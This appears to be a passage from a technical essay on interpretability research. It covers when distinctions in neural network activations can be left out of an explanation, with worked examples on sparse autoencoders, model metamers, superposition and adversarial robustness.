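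The reverse test changes the latents and keeps the error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend the edit h + D(z′ − z), where z′ contains the new latent values. Replacing h with b + Dz′ would also remove the error, so any change in the output could come from the poor reconstruction.

If the output changes while the record stays fixed, the record omits something the model can use. This may not be the feature in question, since the state contains many other things outside the record. The next step is to compare the complete states for the original two inputs. If they are identical, the model has lost the distinction, and the proof about identical states rules out any effect on later output. If they differ, the measurement failed to detect a distinction that is present in the model. If the difference between these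 states changes the output, the model uses the distinction. If it does not, the distinction may be unused, or it may matter only for other inputs or later messages.

The first step can give a false alarm if the combined state could never occur naturally. Suppose h = (f₁, f₁), the observer records the first entry, and the output is the absolute difference between the two entries. The recorded entry determines the whole state, and the output is always 0. But copying the second entry from an input with a different f₁ makes the output 1.

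A related error can occur when researchers copy a single direction instead of the whole unrecorded part. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a case that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose h₁ is 1 for French texts and 0 for others, h₂ is always 0, and the output is h₂, so the output never depends on the language. Copying the component of the French state (1, 0) along the direction (1, 1) into the state (0, 0) gives (1/2, 1/2) and changes the output to 1/2. The edit carries information about the language through a pathway that the model never uses for it. Copying the whole French state gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0.

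The test can also miss information that the model uses. If the recorded part contains another copy of it, changing the rest may have no effect. The test also fails if h omits part of the complete state, such as the key–value cache.

Comparing complete states will nearly always reveal some difference, because different texts almost never produce exactly the same state. Researchers then have to determine whether the difference is larger than the noise or rounding level, and whether later layers amplify it enough to change the output.

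## Whether recovering only usable distinctions is enough

If two configurations put a model in the same complete state, the difference between them cannot affect its later behavior. To conclude from this what researchers should look for, we need the further premise that explaining a behavior requires only the differences that affect it. If that premise is true, researchers can ignore differences between aliased configurations, as well as differences that the activations preserve but the model does not use.

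### The case for the premise

In the example of three directions in a plane, the next layer computed y = ReLU(h₁), so the eight on/off patterns give only three outputs. The output is 1 if only the first feature is active, 1/2 if exactly one other feature is active with it, and 0 for the remaining five patterns. Someone who knows only which of these three groups a pattern belongs to can predict y perfectly. Knowing whether the second or the third feature accompanied the first would not improve the prediction, and an explanation that included this detail would mislead readers into thinking the output depends on it.

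Similar reasoning applies to weights. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq et al., 2024) identifies several ways in which a network's parameters can be redundant, including linear dependence between the activations in a layer. For example, suppose that a₂ is always twice a₁, and the next layer computes u₁a₁ + u₂a₂. Adding 2 to u₁ and subtracting 1 from u₂ changes this sum by 2a₁ − a₂ = 0. Both pairs of weights give the same output, so a description that depends on which pair the network has contains arbitrary detail. Bushnaq and colleagues propose descriptions that stay the same under such changes, and expect them to be easier to interpret.

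The premise needs a tolerance because almost any change to a prompt changes a language model's next-token distribution at least slightly. It becomes useful when behavior is defined more coarsely, such as whether a model refuses a request, or its probability of refusing to within one percentage point.

The premise is also about what a finished explanation contains, not how researchers find one. Researchers usually have to detect or change a distinction before they can show that the model doesn't use it. For example, Elazar and colleagues had to find phrase boundaries in BERT's activations before they could show that removing them hardly affected its predictions.

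Even a complete list of the distinctions a model uses may not be an explanation. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* compares a sparse autoencoder's matrix of directions to a list of a network's weights. Either would let someone reproduce the space of activations without explaining it. For example, the days of the week lie in order around a circle in activation space, but seven separate latents could distinguish the days without capturing their order. If a later layer found the day three days ahead by rotating the circle three sevenths of a turn, an explanation would have to include that order.

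### Groups without a short description

The inputs that a model treats alike may share no property that people have a word for. With 20 on/off features there are 1,048,576 patterns, and a yes-or-no output could divide them in 2^1,048,576 ways. Most of these divisions have no description much shorter than a list of the output for every pattern. Training does not produce a division at random, so the divisions that models learn are probably simpler, but they need not match human concepts.

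In an online discussion of superposition, two participants disagreed about a vision network that uses a single feature for dog heads and car fronts because the two never appear together in its training images. One argued that dog heads and car fronts are the same thing to the network. The other replied that a network can compress two features into one number and still tell them apart, reconstructing both almost perfectly, as long as they do not occur together.

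The two participants had different encodings in mind. Let f₁ be 1 if a picture shows a dog head, and f₂ be 1 if it shows a car front. The first participant imagined a number that increases with either, such as h = f₁ + f₂. A dog head alone and a car front alone both give h = 1, so the later layers cannot distinguish them unless another path carries the difference. With h = f₁ − f₂, the two pictures give 1 and −1, so the later layers can tell them apart.

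The discussion also produced a code that preserves the strength of each feature. Suppose every picture contains either a dog head of strength X or a car front of strength Y, where X and Y are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The layer stores X + 5 for a dog head and Y − 5 for a car front. A later layer can read the object type from the sign, then subtract or add 5 to recover the strength. The sign indicates the wrong object only about 3 times in 10 million. The second participant was therefore right that two features can share a dimension without becoming one concept.

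But the first participant was right that such a network may fail on more general data. If a picture shows both objects and the layer adds their codes, the sum is (X + 5) + (Y − 5) = X + Y. When this sum is 1, a decoder using the old rule outputs a dog head of strength −4 and no car front.

After seeing this code, the first participant revised the claim to say that such a network has a concept for which people have no neat short description. "A dog head or a car front" is still fairly short, but if h = f₁ + f₂, it names two things that the later layers cannot tell apart. People need the distinction between dogs and cars to describe the group, and they can get it only by looking at the pictures that produce h = 1, not from h itself.

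Sometimes a short description exists, but the observer does not know the concept it uses. To someone who has never heard of entropy, for example, a neuron that is active for texts about steam engines, data compression and black holes may seem to respond to three unrelated topics. This person needs to learn some physics, and more precise measurements of the neuron would not help.

The question is harder when different parts of a model divide the same activations differently. *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies* gives the hypothetical example of a model that represents 1,000 animals in a space spanned by 50 attributes, such as being furry or tiny. Some later computations respond to the elephant direction and others to single attributes. An elephant's activation vector equals both the elephant direction and the sum of its attributes, so adding the two gives twice the actual vector. Halving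 every coefficient corrects the sum, but the coefficients then no longer equal the values that the later computations read.

Adam Newgas objected that such a model has no fundamental notion of an elephant, only a combination of attributes. He proposed fine-tuning it on a new fact about animals, such as whether their names score highly in Scrabble. An older computation about elephants' fear of mice would still check for the old attributes, while a newer one would also check for the Scrabble attribute, so the two would no longer share a single concept of an elephant. Bushnaq called this a good example of something to watch out for, but replied that the argument does not depend on this detail, since the animals could have random components as well as their attributes.

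The premise applies to one behavior at a time, so it does not require choosing between these descriptions. An explanation of the model's outputs about elephants can use the elephant direction, and an explanation of its outputs about allergies can use furriness.

### Errors and metamers

Knowing a model's state may be enough to explain why it gave an answer, but not why the answer was wrong. Let W = [1, −1] again, and suppose a later layer labels a text as French if h is greater than 1/2. A French text that mentions a dog gives h = 0, so the layer does not label it as French. The value of h explains the missing label, but h is also 0 for a text that is not French and does not mention a dog, and there the missing label is correct. To explain the error, we have to know that the text was French and that the mention of a dog canceled this out.

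Researchers can search for such cases with model metamers. In vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an input that researchers optimize to match the activations of a reference input at a chosen layer. The search typically starts from random noise. The researcher computes the activations a′ of the current input, compares them with the reference activations a using the relative error

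‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖,

and changes the input slightly to reduce this error. The search repeats these steps, often thousands of times. An adversarial example is roughly the opposite, since it changes the input very little and the output a lot.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2023 study in which Feather and colleagues generated metamers from successive layers of more than a dozen vision networks. People who sorted the images into 16 categories could partly recognize metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell to near chance (about 6%). The same happened with two networks that recognized 793 spoken words. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that an attacker has altered, made the metamers easier to recognize, but not fully recognizable.

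Many of these merged inputs seem to be specific to one network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* that Feather and colleagues found people could recognize a metamer more easily if other networks could recognize it too. Lukas and colleagues therefore optimized each image against several networks in turn, matching layers at 20%, 50% or 80% of each network's depth. This should leave fewer possible changes to the image, just as requiring a vector to lie in the null spaces of two matrices is stricter than requiring it to lie in one. At the deepest of these layers, other networks could not recognize metamers from single networks but could still recognize those from groups of convolutional networks. Lukas and colleagues did not test whether people could recognize them.

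Xu and colleagues applied the method to graph networks, which can classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. They kept the links between nodes fixed and optimized the nodes' features to match the activations in the first layer. For one common architecture on the PubMed dataset, the new features had a cosine similarity of 22% to the originals, but 99.9% of the nodes kept their predicted class. Across six architectures and five datasets, the share of nodes that kept their class ranged from 82% to 99.9%.

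These figures also show that the match was only approximate. The later layers receive the first-layer activations and the fixed links, so if the activations had been identical at every node, every prediction would have stayed the same. Xu and colleagues report that in another test, the metamers' activations were 98.71% similar to those of the originals. If this is a cosine similarity, two activation vectors of equal length would still differ by about 16% of that length.

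Xu and colleagues also tried changing the links instead of the features. The resulting graphs were almost identical to the originals in structure, yet only about 80% of nodes kept their class. They take this to suggest that these networks have no metamers of this kind, but the search may have failed to find them. Links are either present or absent, so the method can only approximate a gradient for them.

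Exact metamers must exist for some image networks. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If these can vary continuously, any layer with fewer numbers has identical activations for some pairs of different images. However, the searches described here find pairs whose activations are at best nearly identical.

The more closely two inputs' activations match, the less we can tell from the activations which input produced them. To explain an error on a metamer, we therefore have to look at both inputs and know the right answer for each.

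Explaining other errors can require recovering distinctions the model does not use. Suppose h = (f₁, f₂), and the model fails a task because its later layers ignore f₁, which the task requires. An observer who recovers only the distinctions the model uses would miss f₁ and could wrongly conclude that the model never encoded it. That mistake affects how to repair the model, since better later layers could correct the error only if the activations contain the missing information.

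### New combinations of features

A network may also receive combinations of features that never occurred in training, such as a picture with both a dog head and a car front. As the set of inputs grows, distinctions that were unused before may begin to matter, and the list of used distinctions cannot get shorter.

An attacker can look for harmful combinations deliberately. Suppose a later layer reads a feature along a direction that overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 100 other features. Changing each of these features by 0.05, always with the sign that increases the reading, raises it by

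100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Many small changes can together make the later layer respond as if the feature it reads were half active. If their signs were random, the combined change would typically be only 0.05.

This suggests that superposition could cause adversarial vulnerability. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a layer with N neurons and calculated pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to latent i. They then defined the number of effective features F and the amount of superposition ψ as

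F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),  ψ = F/N.

If ten latents have equal shares, F is 10. If two latents have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, F is about 1.4, because the second contributes little. A value of ψ = 2 means a layer has twice as many effective features as neurons. In toy models, where the true features are known, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the actual amount of superposition.

The prediction failed when Bereska and colleagues studied simple fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. When the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, adversarial training increased the number of effective features while making the network more robust. The number fell with harder tasks or less capacity.

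This is good evidence against a simple rule that more superposition means more vulnerability. It does not rule out the mechanism in the numerical example, because ψ measures the number of features, not how much they interfere. Suppose each neuron stores one quantity that is equally often positive and negative. An autoencoder with two latents per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative, would give ψ = 2 even though no quantity interferes with any other. Adversarial training might add features while arranging their directions so that an attacker can exploit them less.

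Predicting an attack requires knowing how earlier layers encode features and which combinations an attacker can produce. Reading the activations on ordinary inputs more precisely does not reveal the effects of combinations that never occur in those inputs. But a more precise reading can help detect an attack that is already under way. In the numerical example, the only change available to the later layer is a rise of 0.5 in its reading. A monitor that also reads the other 100 features could detect that they have all shifted, even though the later layer never uses them separately.

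### How the merging arose

A researcher may also want to know why two inputs lead to the same state. Suppose two networks both compute h = f₁ − f₂ and have identical later layers. The first network stores f₁ and f₂ separately in an earlier layer and then subtracts them, while the second never stores them separately. No analysis of h could reveal this difference, but it matters to an engineer who wants to restore the lost distinction. A skip connection from the earlier layer could do this in the first network, but in the second the connection would have to start from the input.

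One can find where a distinction disappears by running the model on both inputs and comparing their activations layer by layer. For small changes, Xu and colleagues use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. If a layer has d inputs and its Jacobian has rank r, then d − r independent directions of change have no effect on the outputs to first order. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 16 outputs, for example, has at least 984 such directions.

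A ReLU can merge more directions. If 6 of the 16 units have negative inputs, their outputs stay at zero under small changes, so the rank is at most 10 and at least 990 directions have no effect. Different units may be inactive for another input, so the merged directions can change. Xu and colleagues reduced the merging by replacing ReLU with a function that has no flat part, adding skip connections and using adversarial training. Wider layers also helped.

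*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding distinctions that disappear between two chosen points in a network. The method searches for an image that changes the activations at the earlier point as much as possible while keeping the activation of one unit at the later point close to its original value. The researchers applied it to ResNet50, an image classifier, using output units for categories such as "cup". Maximizing the change in the pixels mainly altered the image's brightness and contrast, while maximizing the change in middle or deep layers mainly altered its texture or pose.

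The match was loose, with the target unit's activation falling by 34% on average in a test on 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50. The method also constrains only one unit, so other units may still carry the difference. The results therefore show how much variation a single unit tolerates, but don't establish what information the whole network has lost.

Tausani and colleagues also asked 25 people and other networks to sort the images into 12 categories. Images from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognize when the search changed deeper layers, while images from the standard network became easier. The advantage that Feather and colleagues had observed for adversarial training therefore shrank in deeper layers.

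Explaining how two inputs reach the same state requires the inputs and the activations of earlier layers. A full history would also include training, during which feature configurations with identical activations can change the weights differently.

### The restricted claim

The premise holds for the narrower question of how the later computation turns a complete state into a given behavior. For a given set of inputs and tolerance ε, answering that question does not require distinguishing two states if the behavior differs by at most ε between them.

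Suppose the behavior is the probability that a model refuses a request, and ε is 0.05. One can divide the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal intervals and group states by the interval that contains their refusal probability. The refusal probabilities of any two states in a group then differ by at most 0.05. These groups are well defined even though approximate equivalence is not transitive. However, two states just either side of a boundary may have almost the same refusal probability.

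Such groups determine which details an explanation may leave out, but they do not provide the explanation itself. Saying that a model refused because it was in a state that leads to refusal would be uninformative. A useful explanation must also include which features of the input put the model in that state and how the later layers turn the state into a refusal.

If two feature configurations are aliased, meaning they produce the same complete state, an explanation of the later computation can leave out the difference between them. This is true for every behavior and tolerance, given the same later inputs and fixed weights, and no reading of the state could recover the difference anyway. If the state does preserve a distinction, whether an explanation can leave it out depends on the chosen inputs, behavior and tolerance. For example, a distinction that is irrelevant to why a model refused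 one request may be needed to explain why it failed to refuse another.
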